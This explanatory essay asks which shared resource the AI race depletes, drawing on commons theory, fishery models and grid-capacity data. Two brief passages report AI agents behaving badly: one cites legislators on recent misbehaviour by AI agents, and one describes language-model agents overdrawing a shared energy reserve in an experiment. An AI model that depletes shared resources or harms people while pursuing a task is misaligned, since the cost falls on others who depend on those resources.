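# What shared resource does competitive AI development degrade?

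## What a commons is, and why people say AI competition has one

A tragedy of the commons happens when many people draw on one resource, each gains by drawing more, and together they ruin it. Overfishing is the standard example. Writers on artificial intelligence often describe the race to build more powerful systems the same way. Agafonow and Pérez (2026), in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, liken the companies racing toward artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that could match people at all intellectual work) to shepherds who overgraze an open pasture for private gain. They write that the race "is overstretching safety boundaries".

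That leaves open what the pasture is in AI development. A shepherd can watch grass thin out and see whose sheep are eating it, but nobody can watch a safety boundary wear away like that or see who is responsible. People who like the comparison have run into this difficulty themselves. In the forum thread *AI development is a tragedy of the commons*, the original poster starts with a fishing pond and argues that AI has the same dynamic. Everyone has a financial reason to build stronger systems, and each stronger system raises the chance of one that nobody can stop. The poster also noticed that the comparison is imperfect, because overfishing eventually hurts the other fishers, whereas a firm that builds a better AI probably makes its users better off, up to some critical point.

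A commenter replying in the thread went further, arguing that every coordination problem can be stretched into a tragedy of the commons if someone can name the limited resource. Here the resource would have to be something like a world without a hostile AGI, and it is hard to measure that, or to say how use reduces it and what would replenish it. The same commenter pointed out that many remedies for overuse begin by settling who owns the resource and who has the authority to exclude others, which can't be done until the resource is named.

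### Four kinds of good

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rivalrous if one party's use leaves less for others. It is excludable if it is practical to keep out people who have not paid or gained admission. Crossing the two properties gives four kinds of good:

| | Excludable | Hard to exclude people from |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivalrous** | Private good: a loaf of bread | Common-pool resource: a fishery |
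| **Not rivalrous** | Club good: a film at a cinema with empty seats | Public good: a weather forecast on the radio |

A baker can refuse to hand over a loaf, and once somebody has eaten it, it is gone. A cinema can also turn people away, but one more viewer takes nothing from the film. Anyone with a radio can hear a weather forecast, and more listeners don't make it less useful. A fishery is like the loaf in that a fish caught by one boat is lost to every other boat, and like the forecast in that it is hard to keep people out, because the sea is too big to fence.

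Paul Samuelson's 1954 classification had only private and public goods. James Buchanan added clubs in 1965, and Vincent and Elinor Ostrom added common-pool resources in 1977. The Ostroms also argued that excludability and rivalry come in degrees. A nearly empty road is close to a public good, but at rush hour each extra car slows the rest.

People usually take too much from a common-pool resource, whereas they usually provide too little of a public good because they can enjoy it without contributing. Some writers on AI, including Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), have tried the public-goods frame instead.

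In the strict sense, a commons is a common-pool resource, regardless of who owns it, if anyone. A fishery, for example, may belong to a state, a company, a village or nobody. Economists call it open access only when nobody limits who may fish or how much. In ordinary speech, people blur this distinction and also use "commons" for things like a free online encyclopedia, which reading does not deplete.

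### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's herders

The biologist Garrett Hardin made the phrase famous in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), a paper about population growth that took its example from an 1833 pamphlet by William Forster Lloyd. Hardin describes a pasture open to all, where for centuries war, poaching and disease keep the herds small enough for the land to carry. Then those checks weaken. A herdsman who adds one more animal keeps the whole price of the animal and bears only a fraction of the damage from the extra grazing, so he adds it, and then another. Every other herdsman reasons the same way, and the pasture fails even if none of them is wicked or foolish.

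Hardin's essay opens with the nuclear arms race, before it gets to the pasture. It cites Wiesner and York's judgment that both sides were gaining military power while losing security, a dilemma with "no technical solution". Hardin then turns from weapons to the broader class of problems that better science alone will not solve, because they require a change in values or morality. People who now apply the pasture example to an AI race are returning, perhaps unknowingly, to the kind of case Hardin started with.

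Later in the same essay, Hardin applied his argument to pollution, where the harm comes from what people put into the commons rather than what they take out. Each factory owner along a river dumps his waste because his share of the harm costs him less than treating it would. Agafonow and Pérez seem to have this version in mind when they call the AGI tragedy "additive" and "not subtractive". On that reading, the companies are adding danger to a world that can absorb only so much, rather than using up a shared supply of safety.

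Hardin's remedies follow the same division. A pasture can become private property, or stay public with entry rationed by a method such as an auction, a lottery or a queue. Air and water are hard to fence, so pollution calls for laws or taxes that make it cheaper to treat waste than to dump it. His general formula was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", meaning that a majority of the people affected agree to rules that bind everyone, including themselves.

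The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how herders, fishers and irrigators had used shared resources. Her *Governing the Commons* (1990), whose opening appears in Teaching American History's *Reflections on the Commons*, begins by observing that neither the state nor the market had uniformly succeeded in keeping such resources productive, and that some communities had managed them reasonably well for long periods with institutions resembling neither.

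The Nobel Prize's *Economic governance* (2009), a summary of the work for which Ostrom shared that year's economics prize, describes a case very close to Hardin's setting. In the mid-1990s, Mongolian nomads still moved their herds with the seasons, much as they had for centuries. Across the borders, on similar land, the Russian and Chinese governments had settled herders in state collectives, and the grassland had badly degraded. China broke up its collectives in the early 1980s and gave households in Inner Mongolia their own plots, but the degradation continued because private plots also kept herders in one place. Satellite images showed that the grassland did worse under both state and private ownership than under the nomads' group arrangement.

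Farmers in Nepal had long shared water from crude dams of stone, mud and trees, which needed constant repair. The government and foreign donors replaced some of these with well-engineered dams of concrete and steel, but many of the projects failed. Farmers at the head of the canal had once needed the labor of those at the tail to maintain the dam. With a durable dam, they no longer needed that help and could take most of the water.

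Users don't always manage a shared resource best. According to the same Nobel summary, a failure to privatize oil pools in Texas and Oklahoma in the 1930s caused massive waste. But Ostrom undermined Hardin's claim that ruin is inevitable. His herdsmen never talk to one another, make rules or watch each other's herds. In laboratory experiments that Ostrom and her colleagues ran, anonymous and isolated players overharvested a shared resource, much as Hardin would predict, but they took less once the experimenters let them talk. Her 1990 book had already drawn a set of design principles from the arrangements that lasted.

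### From the kind of good to the kind of problem

Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum applied this theory to AI in a 2021 review of writing on collective action, where a group's outcome depends on what many separate actors do. They mainly distinguish cases where each actor's interest roughly matches the group's from cases where it does not. Agreeing on a common technical platform is the first kind of case, because everyone wants a standard and the difficulty is choosing one. A race in which the fastest developer wins by skimping on safety is the second kind. A race is not necessarily harmful, and might bring useful AI sooner, but it becomes dangerous when the wish to win conflicts with the general interest in safe systems.

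The type of good helps decide which case applies. De Neufville explained in his summary of *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that interests are typically easiest to align when a good is excludable and not rivalrous. The provider can then limit it to those who have paid, and there is no fixed supply to fight over. A common-pool resource has neither advantage. It also matters whether one actor can fix the problem alone or many have to contribute. De Neufville and Baum looked at three families of solution (government regulation, private markets and community self-organization) and concluded that none suits every AI problem, which is one reason to work out the type of good before choosing among them.

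The result depends heavily on which good the analyst picks. In *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (2026), the philosophers Babic and Wong apply the same two properties to the United States and China. They argue that a true race is a contest for something rivalrous from which neither side can exclude the other, and that AI models do not fit this definition. Exclusion is possible, since OpenAI has barred Chinese users from its products. One user's gain is also not strictly another's loss, since anyone can download and run the models of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. They conclude that the situation is closer to a stag hunt, a game in which each hunter can catch a rabbit alone but they can catch a stag only together, and that the two countries have more to gain by cooperating.

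But Babic and Wong classify the finished model, whereas a claim about a commons concerns whatever making and selling models might wear down. A cod for sale is a private good whatever the state of the fishery it came from.

### Who is competing, and for what

Two AI contests overlap in late 2026, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. The historian Niall Ferguson describes both in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) and says that neither is meaningfully regulated. The leading American companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, compete partly by releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The companies want to attract customers and investment and to be the first to reach AGI or superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. Their governments want economic and military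 advantage. The White House titled its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race". Arbel and Tokson reject that framing in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), arguing that the contest with China is not a race and is not worth pursuing.

Many of the people racing to develop AI say they want to be able to slow down. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build ways to slow development if that becomes necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Fortune, 2026). The statement, reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), describes each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure". By September, Pachocki had written that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who understands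 the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

This sounds like Hardin's herdsmen. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers, describes companies that all end up spending less on safety than they would prefer, while holding much the same places in the race as before. The outcome is bleaker in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), which presents a formal model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn. Above a certain market size, firms in the model race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value, whereas Hardin's herdsman profited from the cow he added.

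Still, companies can be trapped in a race without sharing a commons. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same predicament as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing on whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. Two suspects in separate cells can face that dilemma without sharing any resource. So the companies' testimony is good evidence that they feel unable to stop alone, but it doesn't identify what shared resource, if any, they are degrading.

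Some doubt that competitors are as trapped in the race as they seem. In *An easy coordination problem?* (2026), Grace asks what makes coordination difficult in practice, given that four of the people apparently giving in to the race also say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk to humanity. Ostrom's work gives some reason to take the question seriously, since a few executives can call each other, unlike Hardin's herdsmen, who don't communicate. Coordination is harder for rival governments.

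### Six candidates for the pasture

People who say that AI competition is using up or damaging something shared have at least six different things in mind.

- Computing power and the energy that runs it concern residents who oppose data centers near their homes, and also economists: *Power Couple?* (2026) models how competition between two developers changes their response to energy costs.
- Skilled people come up among those who worry about safety research, because a race, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns, would divert time and resources away from it, and researchers are the resource that such work most needs.
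- The information ecosystem, meaning the shared body of writing, images and news that people rely on and developers train their models on, attracts scholars of the commons such as Garrido-Merchán, who proposes in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the communities producing AI's raw materials might govern them.
- Public trust in AI companies is a theme among risk specialists, one of whom, in the expert survey *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), expected developers to want to avoid an "AI Three Mile Island", after the 1979 reactor accident in Pennsylvania, for fear of a backlash.
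- The goodwill of governments, or their readiness to leave developers room to work, matters to companies and to the legislators who can withdraw it, such as the sponsors of state safety laws who, in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), called recent misbehavior by AI agents "a warning shot to us all".
- The world's margin of safety, the slack between the danger AI systems pose and what developers and society can detect, correct or withstand, is the candidate of safety researchers and increasingly of company leaders, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, who said in remarks that Axios reported that developers may have to slow down to give society time to "harden".

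## How to test whether something is a depletable commons

Any of the six candidates could be valuable, scarce or under strain without being a commons that competition depletes. Seven questions help tell the difference. They work best in order, because asking how fast a resource recovers is of little use until we can say what the resource is.

1. What is the stock, and how would anyone measure it?
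2. Who draws on it?
3. Does one party's use leave less for others, either by using the resource up or by damaging it?
4. Is it practical to exclude users?
5. How fast does the resource recover, and is there a point of no return?
6. Would fewer or slower competitors draw less?
7. Do the competitors themselves bear the loss, or only outsiders?

The first four questions establish whether a common-pool resource exists, and the fifth establishes how serious its depletion would be. The last two establish whether competition causes the depletion and whether the competitors are in the same position as Hardin's herdsmen.

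### The stock and the people who draw on it

A stock is the amount of something that exists at a given time, such as the tonnes of cod in a bay, while the catch is a flow out of it. A fleet can keep landing the same weight of fish from a shrinking population by working harder, so people who watch only the catch often miss the decline in the stock. *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics* (Parent, Mouysset and colleagues, 2024) describes the economist H. Scott Gordon's 1951 survey of the fisheries of Prince Edward Island, Canada. Catch figures alone would have suggested a steady industry, but Gordon found that landings had not risen in years even though the number of fishermen and traps had grown substantially.

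Some stocks can't be counted in units. *The Environment as a Commodity* (Dasgupta, 1989) treats the atmosphere as common property whose condition a quality index could track, with carbon dioxide emissions lowering the index if they do harm overall. Such an index is enough for the test if the analyst says beforehand what would count as a fall. If nobody can suggest even an indirect measure, the claim of depletion may still be true, but nobody can check it or set a target level for a rule limiting use.

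The next step is to list the users and estimate how much each draws. Ostrom (2009), in *Beyond Markets and States*, recalls a groundwater basin on the California coast where users pumped so much that seawater came in. Water companies, city utilities, oil companies and residents met to work out who was to blame and what to do. If AI developers don't appear on such a list, their race isn't depleting the resource. If they account for a twentieth of the draw, halting AI development entirely would reduce the draw by only a twentieth.

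Users can also differ in kind. Frischmann, Marciano and Ramello (2019), in *Retrospectives*, describe a version of Hardin's pasture with sheep, donkeys and buffalo. The animals graze differently, and the sheep and buffalo fight, so you can no longer tell how crowded the pasture is by counting them all.

### Using up and damaging

A shared resource is rivalrous if people can use it up or damage it. They use it up by taking units out, as boats take fish, and damage it by making what remains worse for everyone, as Hardin's riverside factories do with their waste.

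A resource can be used up and damaged at the same time. Pumping a coastal aquifer removes fresh water and lets in seawater, which spoils some of the rest. With a sink, a shared capacity to absorb something harmful, using it up and damaging it may be the same event. Dasgupta (2025), in *Human Institutions and Ecological Systems, 2*, counts the atmosphere as a sink among the most prominent open-access resources today. Each tonne of carbon dioxide emitted takes up some of the room left for further emissions and slightly worsens the climate for everyone.

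If use does neither, the resource is not a commons, however many people share it. The usual example is an idea. Frischmann and colleagues note that using an idea does not congest or deplete it, and that the danger is that too few people will invest in producing new ones. They also cite Rose's phrase "comedy of the commons" for cases where use leaves more for others, such as a road network, where each additional trader makes trade more worthwhile for the rest, at least until the roads become congested.

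A test modeled on fish may be too strict for things like reputation or trust, which nobody can carry away. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, a study of accidents and self-regulation in the US chemical industry, Barnett and King write that an industry's shared reputation can't physically run out as a fishery can, but can suffer enough damage to threaten the whole industry. As a small example, they mention that news of contaminated spinach hurt sales of all salad products, including those of firms whose spinach was clean.

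The third question covers damage as well as using up, so an intangible resource can pass despite the objection, but somebody still has to show how one party's conduct makes the resource worse for the others. Barnett and King set a similar condition. They argue that if observers can judge each firm separately from its rivals, the firms share no reputation commons, and a scandal at one company is that company's problem. This condition is demanding, and it should be, because people can describe almost any harm as damage to something shared, such as the social fabric. Calling that thing a commons adds nothing unless there is a definite route from one user's act to another user's loss.

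### Exclusion

A resource is not a commons if whoever controls it can practically keep users out, because they can then ration it or charge for it.

Whether something is a depletable commons depends on law and technology as much as on nature. Hardin remarked that a bank robber treats the bank as if it were a commons, and that society has arrangements to keep it from becoming one. Law brought a similar change to fisheries within about a decade. Coastal states had controlled fishing out to 12 nautical miles at most, and the negotiations behind the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea extended that to 200. In *Game Theory and Fisheries*, Grønbæk, Lindroos and colleagues cite an estimate that if every coastal state claimed a zone this wide, the zones would take in 90 percent of the world's commercially exploitable sea fish. The fish hadn't changed, but governments could now keep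 foreign fleets away from most of them. The change was incomplete because about a third of those fish belong to stocks that two or more countries exploit, often because the fish swim between countries' zones or out to the high seas.

Whether anyone could exclude users is a separate question from whether anyone does. Frischmann and colleagues argue that Hardin confused a resource with the way people govern it, and they would reserve the word "commons" for a community's arrangements for sharing something. Under either use of the word, the distinction matters because the remedies differ. If nobody has bothered to fence a pasture, it needs a fence, but if nobody can fence it, its users need some other kind of agreement.

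### Recovery

Fishery economists usually describe how a stock grows back with a logistic curve:

growth = rS(1 − S/K)

S is the stock, K is the largest stock the sea can support, and r sets how fast the stock grows. Growth is slow when there are few fish to breed or the sea is nearly full, and fastest when the stock is half of K. If K is 100 and r is 0.4 per year, growth peaks at 10 units a year, when the stock is 50. A fleet that takes more than 10 units every year will deplete the stock, however large it was at the start.

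If all fishing stopped, a stock that had fallen to 20 would recover to 60 in about four and a half years. If the growth rate r were 0.04, recovery would take about 45 years. People can learn to manage the faster-growing stock by trial and error, but the damage from a single mistake with the slower one might last a working lifetime.

This curve has no point of no return, since even a tiny stock grows back once people leave it alone. Real populations may have a minimum viable size, below which they die out. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, showed that where such a minimum exists and the stock starts out small enough, even a sole owner would make more money by harvesting the resource to extinction than by conserving it. So a point of no return makes the loss permanent, and can also make it too late for ending competition to help.

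An experiment with AI agents shows why a test has to compare the draw on a resource with its rate of recovery. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of the same language model act as households that generate some electricity and need more. They shared an energy reserve that regrew along a logistic curve, and each had instructions to keep its own power on. Their combined need was 11 kilowatt-hours per round. When the reserve's maximum regrowth was 13.75 or 11 kilowatt-hours per round, all three model families tested kept it at or very near its most productive level. When the maximum was 10 or 9.17, every family overdrew. The agents could have avoided this by cutting their flexible demand or putting more of their surplus into the reserve.

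### The fishery model

Economists' Gordon–Schaefer model gives an exact answer to the sixth question, whether fewer or slower competitors would draw less. Gordon (1954) argued in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* that most of what people call depletion or overexploitation at sea is a sign that the fishery yields no rent, or surplus over the cost of fishing. According to Parent and colleagues, the biologist Milner Schaefer gave the model its substantial biological basis, the growth curve above, three years later.

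Keep K at 100 and r at 0.4. Fish sell for 1 per unit. The catch is 0.01 × E × S, where E is fishing effort (boat-days, for example) and 0.01 is the catchability, the share of the stock that one unit of effort takes in a year. Each unit of effort costs 0.2. Lindroos, in the lecture notes *One-player game*, starts from the steady state, in which the catch equals the growth and the stock therefore stays put:

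0.01ES = 0.4S(1 − S/100), which gives S = 100 − 2.5E

Each unit of effort thus lowers the long-run stock by 2.5. Total profit is the value of the catch minus the cost of the effort:

profit = 0.01E(100 − 2.5E) − 0.2E = 0.8E − 0.025E²

A sole owner adds effort until one more unit would add nothing to profit, which happens when 0.8 − 0.05E = 0. Effort is then 16 and the stock is 60. The owner catches 9.6 and spends 3.2, for a profit of 6.4.

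Under open access, new boats keep arriving until profit falls to zero, at 0.8E − 0.025E² = 0. Effort is then 32, twice the sole owner's, and the stock is 20. The fleet catches 6.4 and spends 6.4.

Gordon compared only these two extremes. Grønbæk and colleagues explain that economists began to model contests among a few rivals, each aware of the others, in 1979, after the law-of-the-sea negotiations had left many fish stocks divided between neighboring states. That in-between case is closer to AI, where a handful of companies lead. Lindroos, in *Two-player game*, has each rival choose its own effort, e, while taking everyone else's as given. One rival's profit is e(0.8 − 0.025E), where E is still the total, and it stops adding effort when

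0.8 − 0.025E − 0.025e = 0

With five identical rivals, E is 5e, so each chooses an effort of about 5.3. Together they put in 26.7, which leaves a stock of about 33 and a joint profit of about 3.6. The same steps work for any number of rivals:

| Who fishes | Total effort | Stock | Catch | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sole owner | 16 | 60 | 9.6 | 6.4 |
| Two rivals | 21.3 | 46.7 | 10.0 | 5.7 |
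| Five rivals | 26.7 | 33.3 | 8.9 | 3.6 |
| Ten rivals | 29.1 | 27.3 | 7.9 | 2.1 |
| Open access | 32 | 20 | 6.4 | 0 |

Only the number of competitors changes from row to row. The fish's breeding rate, the quality of the boats, prices and costs all stay the same. Two rivals land more fish than the sole owner, but from a smaller stock and at a lower profit. This is another reason not to judge the state of a resource by how much is taken from it.

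The rivals can't stay at the sole owner's level because each of them gains by exceeding its share. Suppose that five of them agree to split the ideal effort of 16, so that each puts in 3.2 and earns 1.28. If one of them adds a single unit, its profit rises by about 0.30, to 1.58, while each of the other four earns only 1.20. Those four lose 0.32 between them, so the group is slightly worse off, but each of them could raise its own profit in the same way.

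In the model, the stock depends on how much each competitor fishes as well as on how many there are. Five rivals who kept to 3.2 each would leave the same stock of 60 as a sole owner, which is why the question is about slower competitors as well as fewer ones. Grønbæk and colleagues describe research on mackerel in the northeast Atlantic, where several countries without a formal agreement seem to fish at close to the level an agreement would have set. They also describe the trawl fishery for bottom-dwelling fish in British Columbia, where competition was intense when the government limited only who could take part. After the government gave each participant an individual quota, the fishers gradually began to cooperate and at times pressed it to allow a smaller catch.

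Having fewer competitors may not protect a shared resource if each one speeds up. When governments limited the number of fishing licenses, the remaining owners often expanded their boats' capacity to catch fish, even when they all knew that this would eliminate the profit. Likewise, halving the number of AI developers would do little for a shared resource if each remaining developer doubled its use.

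More competitors also make an agreement more valuable and harder to keep. *Stability and success of regional fisheries management organizations* (Pintassilgo, Finus and colleagues) shows this using the same Gordon–Schaefer model for states that compete over one fish stock. The table shows the increase in value, since two rivals would gain 0.7 by acting as one, while ten would gain 4.3.

Competition always lowers the stock in this model, but not always to a ruinous level. University of Ottawa course notes, *Steady-State Analysis of a Fishery*, point out that a sole owner keeps the stock above the level at which growth peaks, while open access can leave it above or below that level. If effort cost 0.6 per unit instead of 0.2, boats would stop arriving once the stock fell to 60. A sole owner with the same costs would keep it at 80, so competition still causes a loss, but it doesn't endanger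 the fishery.

Economists still argue about how general these results are. Banzhaf (2026) replies to a model by Barrett in which open access can be more efficient than restricting entry, and attributes that finding to two restrictive assumptions. In Barrett's model, boats choose whether to fish a given spot but not how hard, and fish move instantly from place to place. Letting boats vary their effort weakens the conclusion. AI developers can vary theirs, so the standard result seems the better guide, though applying it to AI remains an analogy until someone has measured the resource.

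### Who bears the loss

In Hardin's pasture, every herdsman harms the others and is harmed by them. Dasgupta calls this reciprocal harm a defining feature of the problem of the commons. The five rivals in the fishery model also harm one another, and each earns about 0.7 when it could have earned 1.28. Each therefore has a selfish reason to accept a limit, as long as it binds the others too. Dasgupta adds that if all the users are in roughly the same position, a joint limit benefits them about equally, so nobody has to choose between fairness and efficiency.

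If the loss falls only on outsiders, the competitors have no such reason, and an agreement among them would be charity. The loss is then an externality, which may well be serious, but outsiders will have to force or pay the competitors to stop. Dasgupta's example is Brazil's clearing of the Amazon forest, which had absorbed carbon dioxide for the whole world. Brazil suffered some of the loss, but far less than everyone else combined. Dasgupta thought international compensation, perhaps as partial debt relief, was more promising there than negotiation among equals.

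As that example suggests, the answer is often a matter of degree. AI developers who bear a small part of a loss have some interest in preventing it, but they will agree to less protection than the rest of society would want. An analyst therefore needs to estimate how much of the damage the competitors will bear and how soon, since executives may discount a loss that their company won't bear for ten years.

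### Two common errors

Scarcity alone does not make something a commons, though the two are commonly confused. Bread can be scarce and still be a private good. Barnett and King make a similar point about industries that regulate themselves. American nuclear operators did not set up their joint safety institute because they were overusing shared uranium, and brewers did not adopt a common code because shared barley was running out. A shortage of AI chips shows only that one buyer's purchase leaves less for others, which is true of every private good. In an ordinary market, a shortage raises the price, so some buyers drop out and manufacturers have a reason to make more.

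A commons may also show no scarcity for a long time. Hardin's pasture was adequate for centuries, and the AI agents' energy reserve lasted as long as they needed no more than it could replace. An analyst who looks for a commons only after a shortage appears may find it after the damage has begun.

The other mistake is to blame competition for any loss that follows the arrival of AI. Suppose a sole owner has kept a fishery's stock at 60. Then better sonar doubles the catch from each unit of effort, four rivals arrive at about the same time, and the stock falls to 25. A sole owner with the new sonar would have let the stock fall to 55, because fishing had become cheaper. Once the sonar exists, competition accounts for only the drop from 55 to 25. That is most of the loss in this example, but with other numbers it could be very little.

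The right comparison is with the same technology under less competition, not with the world before the technology existed. Image generators may fill the web with convincing fakes, but people would still have used them to make fakes if a single company, or several acting together, had sold them. Competition may have made the problem worse by bringing the tools out sooner or with weaker safeguards, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

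When several users drain a shared reserve, competition may not be the clear cause. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely self-interested users in their experiment would have preserved the reserve under every condition if they gave each round 95 percent of the weight of the one before. At 90 percent, they would have run it down when energy was scarce, much as the AI agents did. Competition alone therefore did not make depletion inevitable, and the agents behaved as though they cared too little about later rounds. The researchers used four agents in every run, so the experiment doesn't show whether one equally shortsighted agent would have preserved the reserve.

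## Computing power and energy

Computing power and the energy behind it are the easiest of the six candidates to count. Developers train and run AI models on specialized chips, which need fast memory and sit in data centers, the largest of which draw as much electricity as a city. Chips, memory and electricity are rivalrous, but sellers supply only customers who pay, so all three are private goods. Competition can make them more expensive without degrading anything shared. If there is a commons here, it is in the power grid, the groundwater and the atmosphere, which these goods depend on.

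### What a shortage of chips does to other buyers

Three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, make nearly all the world's DRAM, the working memory in phones, laptops and servers. AI chips need a stacked version called high-bandwidth memory. Micron says this version takes about three times as much factory capacity to make as the same amount of ordinary DRAM, so each factory line that switches to it removes a lot of ordinary memory from the market. In October 2025, SK Hynix said it had sold all its output for 2026. Micron announced that December that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand, and it told investors to expect the shortage to last beyond 2026. Competition among AI companies made memory scarcer and more expensive for other buyers, including people buying laptops.

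Economists call this a pecuniary externality, meaning an effect on other people that works entirely through prices. Jacob Viner drew the distinction in 1931. Suppose a factory sells 100 chips a month for $30,000 each, until a new AI developer starts bidding and the price rises to $40,000. Buyers as a group now pay $1 million more a month. The earlier buyers have a real grievance, but the manufacturer receives the extra $1 million.

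In the fishery model, by contrast, a sole owner earned 6.4 and five rivals earned 3.6 between them, and nobody received the difference of 2.8. The rivals landed 0.7 less fish and spent 2.1 more on catching it. Higher prices also have opposite effects on supply in the two cases. If fish became more expensive, more boats would go out and the stock would shrink further, whereas higher memory prices lead manufacturers to build factories that eventually produce more memory. This is slow. In late 2025, Micron expected the first output from a new plant in Idaho in mid-2027.

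Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1986 that pecuniary externalities can make society as a whole worse off when markets are incomplete, for instance when people cannot insure against a price rise. Three dominant sellers might also hold back capacity to keep prices high, and a university laboratory that can't afford chips loses research that might have been worth more than another chatbot. These problems are reasons for competition law or subsidies, but a quota, the standard remedy for overfishing, would not increase the supply of chips.

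### Spare capacity on a power grid

Data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's total, according to the International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025). The agency expected their use to reach about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, slightly more than Japan uses today, with servers specialized for AI accounting for almost half of the growth. The location of data centers matters more than the world total because they cluster, and each cluster draws power from one regional grid.

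Customers buy electricity by the unit, but a grid also needs spare generating capacity, which no customer can buy for themselves alone. Supply has to match use from second to second, so operators keep more capacity than they expect to need, in case of a heat wave or a breakdown. If that reserve runs out, the operator has to cut power to whole districts, including those where nobody has increased their use. A large new user that connects without adding a power plant shrinks the reserve for everyone else.

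PJM Interconnection runs the grid and the wholesale power market for more than 67 million people in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C. Its territory includes northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers. PJM expresses its reserve as a margin, the percentage by which generating capacity exceeds the forecast peak in demand, and aims for a margin large enough that shortages should occur on no more than one day in ten years. To secure it, PJM holds auctions in which power plant owners promise, for a fee, to be available in a particular year. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives these results:

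| Year of delivery | Price per megawatt per day | Total paid at that price | Reserve margin | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | 20.4% | 17.7% |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | 18.5% | 17.8% |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | 18.9% | 18.6% |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | 14.9% | 20.0% |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | 14.7% | 20.0% |

The price rose elevenfold, and the margin went from 2.7 points above its target to 5.3 points below. Raising the target accounts for 2.3 points of that change. In 2025/26, PJM also changed how it rates the reliability of power plants, so the first row is not strictly comparable with the rest. Even so, unlike most of the other candidates, the grid has a stock with a published measure and target.

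The last two auctions were the first in PJM's history to leave the whole region short. The shortfall means running the system with slimmer reserves and more risk, though PJM (2026) pointed out when it announced the latest result that it does not necessarily mean blackouts. A study for Pennsylvania's utility regulator modeled what could happen by 2030 if data centers keep growing. DiGangi (2026) reported in *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues* that in the study's worst case, some customers would lose power on more than 13 days a year, over 100 times PJM's standard.

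Coal plant closures are also a cause, and the latest auction secured 2,941 fewer megawatts of coal than the one before. PJM's independent market monitor isolates the effect of data centers by comparing each auction's cost with what it would have been without them. According to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026), the monitor attributes 38 percent of the latest total to data centers, and 46 percent, or $29.4 billion, of the total over the last four auctions. That implies about 49 percent for the first three auctions, so the share has recently fallen.

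Other analysts divide the blame differently. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), by the consultancy E3, looks only at the big jump between 2024/25 and 2025/26. It attributes about half of the jump to growth in demand, primarily from data centers, and the other half to factors such as rule changes and plant retirements. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, mainly blame PJM itself. They rebuilt its planning model and estimate that errors in it cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. These explanations can overlap, since a badly designed auction makes prices rise more for a given rise in demand. Capacity is also only part of the cost of power. Using the monitor's figures, Howland (2026) reported in *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* that data centers accounted for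 that share of all PJM wholesale costs in 2026 up to August.

### Which of these losses belongs to a commons

Most of the extra money is a pecuniary externality, a transfer from the households and businesses that pay more to the owners of power plants. PJM capped the price in the last three auctions. In its simulation of the latest one without the cap, the price would have been $554.72 and the total $13.3 billion higher, for only 77 more megawatts. PJM cautions that sellers might have bid differently without a cap, but with the plants then on offer, nearly all of the increase would have been a transfer.

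The fall in the reserve margin is a different kind of loss because nobody gains the reliability that other customers lose. In that respect, it is like the missing profit in the fishery.

Sharing grid costs also puts companies in a position like that of Hardin's herdsman. Suppose a new data center needs a $100 million power line, the utility spreads the cost over all its customers, and the data center uses 2 percent of the electricity. The company then pays $2 million, so it will want the line even if it gains only $3 million from it. Every other company in its position will reason the same way. Maryland's consumer advocate sees this danger in a special purchase of generating capacity that PJM has planned as a backstop for its shortfall. *Maryland Consumer Advocate Challenges PJM Plan to Buy Power* (Azhar 2026) reports the advocate's estimate that the original plan could have cost customers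 as much as $562 million over the long term. PJM has since proposed to divide the cost according to where large users are growing.

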